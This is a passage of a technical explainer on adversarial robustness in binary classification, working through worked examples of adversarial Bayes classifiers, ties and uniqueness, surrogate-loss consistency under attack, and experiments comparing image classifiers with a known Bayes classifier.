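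They therefore give each input its own region. If class 1 is more likely at an input, the region contains every location that is closer to this input than to any location where class 0 is at least as likely. In the example with four points, the region of (1, 1) is the whole first quadrant. They prove that even if the adversary can move each input anywhere within its region, the rule is as accurate as a Bayes classifier is without an adversary. No classifier can match this accuracy with larger regions for all inputs at once.

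Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider the label of a tied input (η = 1/2) arbitrary, so its region contains only the input itself and gives it no protection. On the mixed interval, their guarantee therefore leaves out half of the data. By convention, they give all of these ties label 1, so the label changes at −1 and the adversarial risk at a budget of 0.1 is 0.28125.

### Samples instead of supports

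In practice, we don't know the supports. If we use the training examples in their place, we get the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which fails where classes overlap but can work well when they are separated. Suppose that every possible input lies within δ of a training example of its own class. After an input moves a distance t, it is at most t + δ from an example of its own class and at least D − t from any example of the other. The rule therefore still classifies it correctly if t is less than (D − δ)/2.

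A small δ can require a very large training set. Suppose the data fill a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Then δ = 0.1 requires at least 5¹⁰ examples, or nearly 10 million. Real data often occupy a much smaller part of the space and so require fewer examples.

Other learning methods treat the empty space differently, and some never approach the nearest-support rule. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show this for histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each. A cell without data has no votes, so it gets a default label, which is class 1 under their convention. On the four points, every class-0 input is therefore vulnerable once the adversary can move it out of its cell, which gives an adversarial risk of 1/2. More data increases this vulnerability because the method then uses smaller cells.

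For nearest-neighbour voting, they prove that convergence to the rule on every distribution requires the number of neighbours to grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size but more slowly than the sample size. They also study kernel classifiers, in which every training example votes with a weight that falls with distance, and the result can depend on how fast it falls. Suppose 99% of the examples are at −1 with class 0 and 1% are at 1 with class 1. If the weight is proportional to the inverse square of the distance, class 0 wins at 0.5 by about 11 to 1, although class 1 is three times closer. If the weight falls exponentially, by a factor of e for every 0.1, class 1 wins there by more than 200 to 1. Both versions can label the training examples correctly.

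Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared the two types of kernel on artificial data arranged in circles of different sizes, with 20% of the labels flipped. They let the adversary use a reduced version of each input's region. With the exponential kernel, accuracy under attack approached 80%, the best possible value, as the training set grew. With the polynomial kernel, ordinary accuracy was good, but accuracy under attack didn't approach 80% and was worse for larger regions. Each figure is an average over three trials of only 20 test points, so the experiment can confirm the general pattern but not precise values.

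### Measured distances between classes of images

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a selection of ImageNet's classes). For each training and test image, they searched for the closest training image of a different class. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is half the training separation divided by the usual attack budget.

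| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Half the training separation, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

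The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples. Two are copies of the same image with different labels, which makes them an exact tie in the training set, and the third is a very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

Apart from these exceptions, for each dataset some classifier has zero adversarial risk on the training images at the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data, and they blame current training methods for the losses seen in practice. The measurements support this for the images in the datasets. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample could contain closer pairs, so the measurements don't establish that the underlying classes are separated.

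None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 was within 0.22 of a training image of another class. If they are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of new images would come this close. This bound applies only to distances from the existing training images, not to distances from every image that could occur. A new image can also be far from the other classes and even farther from its own, so its nearest training image can still have the wrong label.

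### The choice of distance

Which labels remain free depends on how we measure distance. At a budget of 1, if we measure distance in a straight line, the protected region around each of the four data points is a disc, and 21% of the square from −2 to 2 remains free. If distance is the largest change in either coordinate, the regions are squares and none of it remains free. If distance is the sum of the two changes, the regions are diamonds and 50% remains free.

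The distance can also create ties within the nearest-point rule. If distance is the largest change in either coordinate, the location (3, 0.5) is exactly 2 from both (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have different classes. Such ties fill wedges of the plane. They are harmless at budgets up to 1 because no input can reach them, but the rule still needs a convention for them.

For images, the choice determines which attacks the guarantee covers. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, a change of nearly 1, when the separation of MNIST allows only 0.37. The measurements also don't show whether the guarantee holds against an adversary with a straight-line budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Straight-line distance is never smaller than the largest single change, so the table guarantees a straight-line separation of at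 least 0.212, but the proof needs more than 1. For small rotations, Awasthi and colleagues left open even whether a classifier with the lowest adversarial risk always exists.

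## Distributions on which the attack itself creates ties

The free labels around the four points are in places without data. An attack can also free labels where there is data, even where every input has the same class. Frank gives an example on the line. Class 0 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. Class 0 makes up a tenth of the data. The classes don't overlap, so the Bayes classifier makes no errors, and no input between −1 and 1 is a tie.

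### A free interval where the class is certain

Suppose the adversary can move inputs by any distance up to and including 1/8. A classifier that labels everything 1 gets all class-0 inputs wrong and all class-1 inputs right, with or without an attack, so its standard and adversarial risks are both 0.1. No classifier has a lower adversarial risk at this budget.

Changing the label to 0 on any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8, in one piece or in stripes, leaves the adversarial risk at 0.1. The class-1 inputs all lie more than 1/4 from 0, so none can reach the relabelled part. A class-0 input is safe only if everything within 1/8 of it has label 0. Because the interval is only 1/4 long, at most the input at 0 can meet this condition.

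The standard risk falls because, when nobody attacks, the classifier now correctly classifies the class-0 inputs in the relabelled part. Relabelling the whole interval halves the standard risk to 0.05.

| Inputs with label 0 | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, budget 0.05 | Budget 1/8 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All from −1/8 to 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
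| Very fine stripes from −1/8 to 1/8 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| All from −1/4 to 1/4 (the Bayes classifier) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The first three classifiers tie under adversarial training at a budget of 1/8. The second is the most accurate of them, and also the most robust if the real attacks are weaker than expected. If the attacks are stronger, giving label 1 to everything is safer. Frank points out that choosing carefully among the solutions can reduce the accuracy lost in gaining robustness. One way is to minimise the adversarial risk plus a tiny multiple of the standard risk, which here selects the second classifier.

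For budgets between 1/8 and 1/4, the free interval runs from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε, and relabelling all of it lowers the standard risk by (1 − 4ε)/10. Frank's paper gives a figure four times as large, which doesn't fit the densities. For budgets below 1/8, the labels are no longer free. An unbroken interval labelled 0 then protects some class-0 inputs from the attack, so a classifier without one is no longer optimal.

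### Letting the adversary move first

So far, the adversary has chosen its moves after seeing the classifier. Now suppose it moves first. It shifts every input by at most ε, and then someone who knows the shifted distribution of each class picks the classifier with the lowest error on the shifted data. The adversary tries to make that error as high as possible.

The adversary gains nothing by moving first, before the classifier is chosen. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, extend a theorem by Pydi and Jog to prove that the highest error the adversary can force by moving first equals the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, so moving first is no disadvantage either. A way of moving the inputs that reaches this value is an optimal attack.

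In the example, an optimal attack at a budget of 1/8 moves every class-0 input 1/8 away from 0 and every class-1 input 1/8 towards 0. On each side of 0, class 0 then has weight 1/5 between 1/8 and 3/8, and class 1 has weight 3/5 between 1/8 and 7/8. Class 1 is more common wherever there are moved inputs, so the best response is to answer 1 everywhere, which has an error of 0.1. Therefore, no classifier has an adversarial risk below 0.1.

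After this attack, the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 is empty. It held a twentieth of the data, all of class 0, and the attack has turned it into a tie without data. (Not every place that the attack empties is free. The strip from 7/8 to 1 is empty too, but giving it label 0 would cause new errors on the class-1 inputs that start there.)

### Degenerate sets and uniqueness

Frank calls a set degenerate for an adversarial Bayes classifier if we can relabel its points in any way without raising the adversarial risk. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if the set on which they disagree is degenerate. If all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. At a budget of 1/8, the example has infinitely many adversarial Bayes classifiers, but they are all equivalent up to degeneracy.

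The definition matters because two solutions can also disagree on a region where not every labeling is optimal. On the mixed interval at a budget of 0.1, thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 are both optimal, but labeling the space between them in alternating stripes raises the adversarial risk, so uniqueness up to degeneracy fails.

Frank's Theorem 3.4 gives two tests for uniqueness when the data have a density and the budget is positive. Each is equivalent to the definition:

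- Every adversarial Bayes classifier makes the same amount of error under attack on class 0. Since the total is the same for all of them, the error on class 1 is then the same too.
- Some optimal attack leaves no probability at places where the moved inputs of the two classes are equally common.

These are the tests for the ordinary Bayes classifier, applied to the attacked data. The second test concerns only ties with data. Two solutions are equivalent if they disagree only where an optimal attack leaves no inputs. If it leaves some inputs where they disagree, those inputs must be tied, and the solutions are not equivalent.

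The word "some" is needed because another optimal attack may create unnecessary ties. In the first example, the adversary could move only a third of the class-1 inputs between 1/4 and 1/2 towards 0 by 1/8. Of the other two thirds, it could move those between 1/4 and 3/8 outwards by 1/8 and leave those between 3/8 and 1/2 where they are. If it does the same on the other side of 0 and moves class 0 as before, both classes have weight 1/5 between 1/8 and 3/8 on each side. The best classifier still has an error of 0.1, so this attack is also optimal, but a fifth of all inputs are tied. Uniqueness still holds because the first attack leaves no ties.

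Frank proves that, on the line, a degenerate interval inside the support is at most 2ε long. The interval in the example has exactly this length. Conversely, any stretch of a single label that is at most 2ε long belongs to a degenerate set. If the support is an interval and both classes can occur at almost every input, the only free labels within the adversary's reach are those of the boundary points.

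Both of these conditions are needed. In the first example, the class of every input is certain. Another example has gaps in the support instead. With a budget of 1, the data lie in three blocks of length 1, with a gap of length 1 between neighbours:

| Block | Share of the data with class 0 | Share with class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

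One adversarial Bayes classifier gives label 1 to everything to the left of −0.5, and its adversarial risk is 0.36. The labels in the middle block don't affect this risk, because however we label the block, each input there has a neighbour with the other label within reach, so the adversary can always make the classifier wrong about it. The labels do affect the standard risk, because four fifths of the inputs in the block have class 0. The standard risk is 0.2 if the block gets label 0 and 0.32 if it gets label 1.

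### Two bell curves

The effect of the budget is easiest to see for the two equally common bell curves from earlier, which have standard deviation 1 and are centred at −1 and 1. The Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0 and a standard risk of 0.159.

At a budget of 0.5, the optimal attack shifts class 0 right and class 1 left by 0.5. The shifted inputs follow bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5. These curves still cross only at 0, so ties have probability zero and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. It is the same classifier as before, so robustness does not reduce accuracy in this case. Its adversarial risk is 0.309.

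At a budget of 1, the same attack centers both bell curves at 0. The two classes then have identical distributions, so every moved input is a tie and no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 0.5.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.5 | 0.691 |
| Label 0 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label 1 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
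| Label 1 at −1 only | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.933 |

At a budget of exactly 1, every threshold on the line has a risk of 0.5, because moving the threshold lowers the error on one class by as much as it raises the error on the other. The classifier in the last row shows why uniqueness fails. Its label-1 set lies between the empty set and the whole line, which are both optimal, but its risk is 0.841 because the attack can move every class-1 input to a point with label 0 and 68% of class-0 inputs to −1, where the label is 1.

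Above a budget of 1, only the two constant classifiers remain optimal, and uniqueness still fails because one misclassifies all of class 0 and the other all of class 1. Both are optimal only because the classes are balanced. If class 1 made up 60% of the data, always answering 1 would have a risk of 0.4 and always answering 0 a risk of 0.6. Frank observes that when one class is more common, uniqueness often fails only at a few budgets, and leaves the reason as an open question.

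### Finding all solutions on a line

For data on the line with a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a regular one, in which every stretch of a single label is longer than 2ε. Frank uses this fact to find all solutions. Suppose the label changes from 0 to 1 at a. At an optimal position, the class-1 inputs that a small move to the right exposes balance the class-0 inputs that it protects, as on the mixed interval:

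p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε).

For a change from 1 to 0 at b, the condition is p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε). With a budget of zero, both reduce to p0 = p1, the condition for the boundary of the Bayes classifier. The balance must also be a minimum of the risk and not a maximum, which gives a condition on the slopes of the densities. Where a density jumps, the position that puts the jump at distance ε is a candidate as well. The procedure has four steps:

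1. List all positions where a label change meets these conditions.
2. Form every regular classifier whose label changes are on the list.
3. Work out which of these classifiers would be equivalent up to degeneracy.
4. Compare the adversarial risks of the ones that are not equivalent.

Take the densities p0 = (1 + x)/6 and p1 = (1 − x)/3 on the interval from −1 to 1, so that class 1 makes up two thirds of the data. The balance conditions give a = (1 − ε)/3 and b = (1 + ε)/3. We discard a because it is a maximum of the risk. This leaves three classifiers: label 0 everywhere, label 1 everywhere, and label 1 to the left of b. Their adversarial risks are 2/3, 1/3 and (2/9)(1 + ε)².

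The threshold classifier is best as long as (1 + ε)² is below 3/2, or ε is below about 0.225. As the budget ε rises to this value, the threshold moves from 1/3 to about 0.41. For larger budgets, it is best to answer 1 everywhere. The best classifier is unique except at the budget where these two are equally good.

In most of Frank's examples, each point where the adversarial Bayes classifier changes label is within ε of a point where the Bayes classifier does. If both classifiers also assign label 1 on the same number M of intervals, and neither density exceeds K, the adversarial Bayes classifier's standard risk is at most 4εMK above the lowest possible. The exception among the examples is a pair of bell curves with the same centre but different widths. If both classes are equally common and centred at 0, with standard deviations of 2 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, the Bayes classifier gives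 label 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. At an attack budget of ε = 0.5, the best interval runs from −2.35 to 2.35, so each end moves by about twice the budget. The standard risk rises from 0.339 to 0.389. Even so, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every budget, because widening the interval leaves no ties where there is data after the attack.

The procedure works only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, there may be no solution regular enough for the balance conditions, and Frank leaves a general method as an open problem.

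### Ties at every positive budget

Even when the Bayes classifier is unique, the best classifier under attack may not be, however small the attack's budget. Frank's Example 4.5 has data spread evenly from −1 to 1. The probability of class 1 is 1/4 at every input up to 0 and 3/4 at every input above 0. No input is close to a tie. The Bayes classifier changes its label at 0, has a standard risk of 1/4, and is unique.

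Now put the threshold at some y between −ε and ε, with a budget of at most 1/3. The classifier is wrong under attack about all class-0 inputs to the right of y − ε and all class-1 inputs to the left of y + ε. These errors have probability

1/8 + (3/8)(ε − y) + 1/8 + (3/8)(ε + y) = 1/4 + (3/4)ε.

The position y cancels, so at a budget of 0.1 every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 0.325. Their standard risks range from 0.25 at y = 0 to 0.275 at either end. Filling the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 with very fine stripes gives an adversarial risk of 0.4, so the interval is not degenerate.

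The attack creates the tie by bringing the two majorities together. It moves the class-0 inputs between −2ε and 0 to the right by ε and the class-1 inputs between 0 and 2ε to the left by ε. Both groups have weight 3/8, so they match exactly when they end up between −ε and ε. The attack also keeps the remaining inputs of each class out of this interval, and they stay outnumbered wherever they were outnumbered before. At a budget of 0.1, the tied inputs make up 15% of the data. Above a budget of 1/3, the two constant classifiers are the best, and uniqueness fails for the same reason as with the bell curves.

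The tie can also occur without a sudden jump at 0. Suppose the probability of class 1 rises linearly from 1/4 to 3/4 over a ramp of width w centred at 0. At budgets below w/2, the only balanced position is y = 0. At larger budgets ε, the adversary can move points from either side of the ramp to the threshold, and all thresholds within ε − w/2 of 0 are equally good again. If w = 0.02, the tie returns at budgets above 0.01.

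Frank expects that if the Bayes classifier is unique and the densities are regular enough, uniqueness under attack holds for sufficiently small budgets, but has not proved this in general. The ramp shows how small the budget may have to be.

### Scores that hover around zero

Ties after the attack have a practical consequence because training doesn't minimise the adversarial risk directly. An error count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimise it. The network computes a score f(x), and the classifier gives label 1 where the score is positive. Training minimises a surrogate loss, which is φ(f(x)) for an input of class 1 and φ(−f(x)) for one of class 0. Common choices are the logistic loss, φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), and the hinge loss, φ(s) = max(1 − s, 0). Adversarial training replaces the loss at each input with the highest loss that the adversary can cause within the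 budget.

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average to the minimum always drives the probability of error to its minimum too. Without an adversary, most common convex losses are consistent, because a convex loss only has to be differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there.

Without an attack, ties do no harm. At a tie, a score of s has an average loss of (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2. For a convex loss, this is at least φ(0), so a score of 0 minimizes it. A sequence of scores can approach 0 with different signs at different points, but both labels are equally good at a tie. Under attack, the pattern of signs matters, but the surrogate loss hardly depends on it when the scores are near 0.

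For a counterexample, let both classes be equally common and spread evenly over the interval from −ε to ε. Any constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is optimal. Now let the score be 1/n at 0 and −1/n everywhere else.

1. Every class-0 input can reach 0, where the label is 1, so the adversary can make the classifier wrong about it.
2. Every class-1 input can reach a place with label 0, so the classifier is wrong about it too. The adversarial risk is 1 for every n.
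3. In both cases, the highest loss within reach is φ(−1/n). As n grows, this tends to φ(0), the lowest possible value.

| n | Logistic loss under attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7444 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6982 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6936 | 1 |
| Best possible | 0.6931 | 0.5 |

The idea comes from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022), which puts all the data at a single point and gives that point the opposite sign from its surroundings. Meunier and colleagues conclude that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted the idea to data spread over a ball.

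The result also holds for the linear score f(x) = x/n, so it doesn't depend on a score that is discontinuous at one point. The label changes at 0, which the attack can reach from every input, so the adversarial risk is also 1, while the surrogate loss tends to the minimum.

Whether a convex loss is consistent depends on how one treats a score of exactly 0. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) had already reported negative results for convex losses, but it counted a score of 0 as an error for both classes. Meunier and colleagues object that under this convention convex losses fail even without an adversary. If both classes are equally likely at a point, a score of 0 minimises the surrogate loss there but has a risk of 1, whereas predicting either class has a risk of 1/2. The scores in their own counterexample are never 0.

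### Consistency and uniqueness

Consistency under attack can also fail when the two classes are not identical. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For the two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, the logistic loss is therefore consistent at every budget below 1 and inconsistent from 1 upwards. In Example 4.5, it is inconsistent at every positive budget.

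One half of the proof starts from an optimal attack after which ties have probability zero. If the surrogate loss is close to its minimum, the scores must be close to the best scores for the inputs as moved by this attack. Away from ties, those best scores have the correct sign and are not near 0. The worst loss within the attack's reach of an input must also be close to the loss at the point where the optimal attack moves it. If the score at that point is clearly on the correct side of 0, so is every other score within reach, at least in sign, and the input is safe.

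For the other half, suppose uniqueness fails. Frank takes the smallest and largest solutions and picks a labelling between them that is not a solution. The best score is 0 where the two solutions disagree, so Frank assigns scores of 1/n and −1/n there according to this labelling. As n grows, the surrogate loss tends to its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at the labelling's higher value.

The mixed interval shows what this allows. At a budget of 0.1, shifting class 0 to the right and class 1 to the left by 0.1 is an optimal attack. It leaves the classes tied between −0.9 and 0.9, where 45% of the moved inputs end up. Consider classifiers with a score of −1 to the left of this interval and 1 to the right of it:

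| Scores between −0.9 and 0.9 | Hinge loss under attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 below 0 and 1 above 0 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Very fine stripes of −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.5545 | 0.5 |
| Very fine stripes of −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Stripes with scores far from 0 nearly double the hinge loss. Stripes with scores near 0 are just as fragile, but they raise the loss less than 1% above the minimum. Adversarial training with a convex loss therefore removes stripes reliably only if the scores don't shrink towards 0 in the tied region.

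Inconsistency means only that a bad sequence of scores exists, and none of these papers tests whether training follows one. The theorem also allows any scoring function and assumes that the distribution is known exactly.

The problem also can't arise if some classifier has an adversarial risk of zero. Meunier and colleagues prove that any loss that is consistent without an adversary is then consistent under attack too. This case includes classes whose supports are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are far enough apart at the usual budget. If the supports of the underlying classes are too, inconsistent losses can't explain why networks trained on such images remain vulnerable.

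The requirement of a density excludes finite training sets, on which equivalence can fail to be transitive. In the earlier example, class 0 is at −1, class 1 is at 1, and the adversary can move inputs by up to and including 1. The classifiers that assign label 1 from 0 upwards, only above 0, and everywhere all have the lowest possible risk, 1/2. Under Frank's definition, the first is equivalent to each of the others, but the second and third are not equivalent to each other, because the adversary can cause both inputs to be misclassified if we assign label 1 to some points between −1 and 0 but not to 0 itself.

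### Losses that penalise indecision

If the trouble comes from scores near 0, one remedy is a loss that a score of 0 does not minimize at a tie. Meunier and colleagues proposed the shifted sigmoid loss φ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(s − τ)), with τ > 0. They proved that such losses have a weaker, pointwise form of consistency and conjectured that they are fully consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture by showing that a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when the lowest value of (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2 is below φ(0).

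| Loss | Average loss at a tie with score 0 | Lowest average loss at a tie | Consistent under attack for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, not shifted | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid, shifted by τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays there. At a tie, a score of at least ρ in either direction gives an average loss of 1/2, while a score of 0 gives a loss of 1. Minimizing the loss therefore requires choosing a class at a tie, but either class is equally good. On the mixed interval with ρ = 1, the timid stripes have a ρ-margin loss of 0.5 under attack, while a confident single threshold has 0.275. These values equal the adversarial risks, so the loss ranks the two classifiers correctly here.

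No convex loss passes the test, and non-convex losses are harder to minimise. The ρ-margin loss is also flat for all negative scores, so a gradient method gets no signal from an input that the classifier gets confidently wrong. Consistency guarantees a good classifier only if training gets close to the minimum.

Consistency also doesn't determine how small the excess surrogate loss must be to make the excess adversarial risk small. Frank and Niles-Weed gave a first answer for the ρ-margin loss by bounding the excess adversarial risk by a constant multiple of the excess surrogate loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) extends these linear bounds to every loss that is consistent under attack for all distributions.

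For other losses, including convex ones, the bound depends on the distribution. If there is no adversary and η, the probability of class 1, is always at least α away from 1/2, then the excess risk is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by φ(0) − C(1/2 − α), where C(η) is the lowest average loss possible at an input with that η. For the logistic loss and α = 1/4, the excess risk is at most about 7.6 times the excess surrogate loss. Frank also proves a linear bound under attack, but the condition must hold for the data after an optimal attack.

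In the example above with class 0 in the middle, the optimal attack that empties the central interval leaves η equal to 3/4 or 1 wherever there are inputs. The condition therefore holds after the attack with α = 1/4. In Example 4.5, η is 1/4 or 3/4 before the attack, which satisfies the same condition, but every optimal attack leaves some inputs tied.

If ties have probability zero after the attack but near-ties do not, Frank gives a further bound that depends on the distribution and applies whenever the loss is consistent for that distribution. No such bound is possible for the logistic or hinge loss on the mixed interval. Without an adversary, the excess risk never exceeds the excess hinge loss. But under attack, the timid stripes have an excess hinge loss of 0.0045 and an excess adversarial risk of 0.225, and smaller scores make the excess hinge loss arbitrarily small without changing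 the excess adversarial risk. It is still an open question whether the new bounds are the best possible.

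## Image networks compared with a known Bayes classifier

The theory of surrogate losses shows that training could produce fragile labels in a tied region, but not that it does. Measuring how much of a network's fragility comes from free labels requires the Bayes classifier for its data, which nobody knows for photographs. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore generated images from distributions they could write down. Their networks are small by today's standards, so the figures may not carry over to current models, but the design separates causes of fragility that are confounded in experiments on photographs.

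### Faces and digits with known densities

Richardson and Weiss started from two collections of real images: the MNIST digits and CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". For each class they fitted a mixture of factor analysers. Each component of the mixture produces an image as

x = μ + Az + noise,

where μ is an average image, z is a short list of random numbers (10 for faces, 6 for digits), and the matrix A turns these numbers into changes across the whole image. A component is thus a flat sheet of images with a little noise around it. Many sheets together approximate a curved surface.

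They then drew new training and test images from the fitted mixtures. Since the formula for each density is known, a computer can calculate p0 and p1 for any image and choose the class with the larger weight. They created twelve tasks with faces, such as telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and three with digits, such as telling 0 from 6. The two classes in each task were equally common, and the Bayes classifier labelled every test image correctly in all 15 tasks.

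The generated images are somewhat blurred but close to real photographs. On five face tasks, networks trained on generated images were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

### When the Bayes classifier is robust

Each dataset has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every component. Richardson and Weiss prove that if the matrices A also stretch their sheets by equal amounts, then as the noise shrinks, the Bayes classifier gives almost every image the class of the nearest sheet. As with the nearest-support rule, changing the label then takes a move of at least half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes, in any number of dimensions.

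Measurements agree with the theorem. In the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other class was 6.2, and an attack on the Bayes classifier had to change an image by 3.3 on average.

In the asymmetric version, each class also has a component of outliers, centred near the average of all images, with a noise level of 0.5. This makes the Bayes classifier fragile, as a one-dimensional example with invented figures shows. Suppose class 1 is concentrated around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. One percent of class 0 is spread around the same point with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rest is far away. The density of class 1 falls so steeply that, beyond 0.041 on either side, an input is more likely to be a class-0 outlier. A move of about 0.04 therefore changes the Bayes classifier's decision on nearly every class-1 input, even though ties have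 probability zero.

The asymmetric images behaved in the same way. The average change needed to fool the Bayes classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male/female, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6.

Even when a Bayes classifier is fragile, a nearby classifier can be robust and almost as accurate. In the one-dimensional example, moving the boundaries from ±0.041 to ±0.25 makes class 1 about six times harder to attack and adds only 0.16 percentage points to the standard risk.

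### Four classifiers under attack

Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional neural network and two support vector machines (SVMs) on the symmetric images. Training an SVM means finding the boundary with the widest margin to the training examples. The linear SVM has a flat boundary, while the RBF SVM adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on training examples, so its boundary can curve.

Richardson and Weiss set no fixed limit on the size of the changes an attack could make. For each test image, an attack searched for a small change that altered the label, and they recorded the straight-line length of that change. On faces, changes with an average length below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of around 3 visibly altered the face. The table gives average lengths over the successful attacks.

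| Task | Bayes classifier | Neural network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The neural network was fragile in all 15 tasks, though much less so on digits than on faces. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 98% to 100%. The linear SVM, which was even more fragile, scored 100% in every task, and the RBF SVM scored between 86% and 100%. Making the neural network wider or deeper, or training it on up to a million images, did not noticeably improve its robustness.

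The RBF SVM's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the eyeglasses task, the attack failed on 22% of the images. The SVM classified every unaltered image correctly, so an adversary with no limit on the change could always succeed by turning an image into one from the other class. The failures therefore show that the attack was imperfect, and it may also have missed smaller changes to the other images. The figures for the Bayes classifier are more reliable because the distances between the sheets support them.

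The ranking was the same on real photographs, for five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. But nobody knows the best possible accuracy on these tasks, and the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network on CIFAR-10.

### Labels that cost almost nothing

The symmetric datasets have no ties without data, because the noise spreads in every direction and makes both densities positive at every possible image. Ties with data have probability zero, as they always do for two different mixtures of Gaussians. A network's score varies continuously, so any wrong label extends over a small region with positive probability. Strictly speaking, free labels therefore explain none of the network's fragility here. A network with exactly the lowest standard risk would be as robust as the Bayes classifier.

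But the positive probabilities can be extremely small. For example, a classifier could match the Bayes classifier except that it reverses the label of every image more than 0.86 from the average in one direction, chosen so that images vary along it only through the noise. An adversary could fool this classifier on almost any image with a change of about 0.86, the figure for the neural network in the smiling task. An unaltered image gets a reversed label only if its noise exceeds 86 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Among a million training images, the largest noise in that direction is about 0.05, so the training set contains no evidence against the reversed labels.

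A wrong label in these places adds almost nothing to the overall error, but only because both class weights are minute. The places aren't near-ties in the earlier sense. An image at a distance of 0.9 from the nearest class-0 sheet and 5 from the nearest class-1 sheet is more likely to have class 0 by a factor with tens of thousands of digits, so η is practically 0. The margin assumption of Audibert and Tsybakov concerns only near-ties, so it doesn't cover these places.

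In such regions the learning method determines the label. An RBF SVM with narrow bumps tends to follow the closest training examples, and Richardson and Weiss chose the narrowest bumps that still gave high accuracy. The linear SVM must extend one flat boundary through the whole space. Its fragility shows that the labels in these regions can make a classifier fragile even without stripes, because a smooth boundary can still pass too close to the data.

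### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A network can be fragile for three different reasons:

- **Free labels:** the network is as accurate as possible, or practically so, but has a bad labelling where the standard risk is indifferent.
- **Incomplete learning:** the network makes avoidable errors on ordinary inputs, and the adversary moves other inputs into the regions where it makes them.
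- **Fragile optimum:** every Bayes classifier is fragile, so a network that comes close to one is fragile too.

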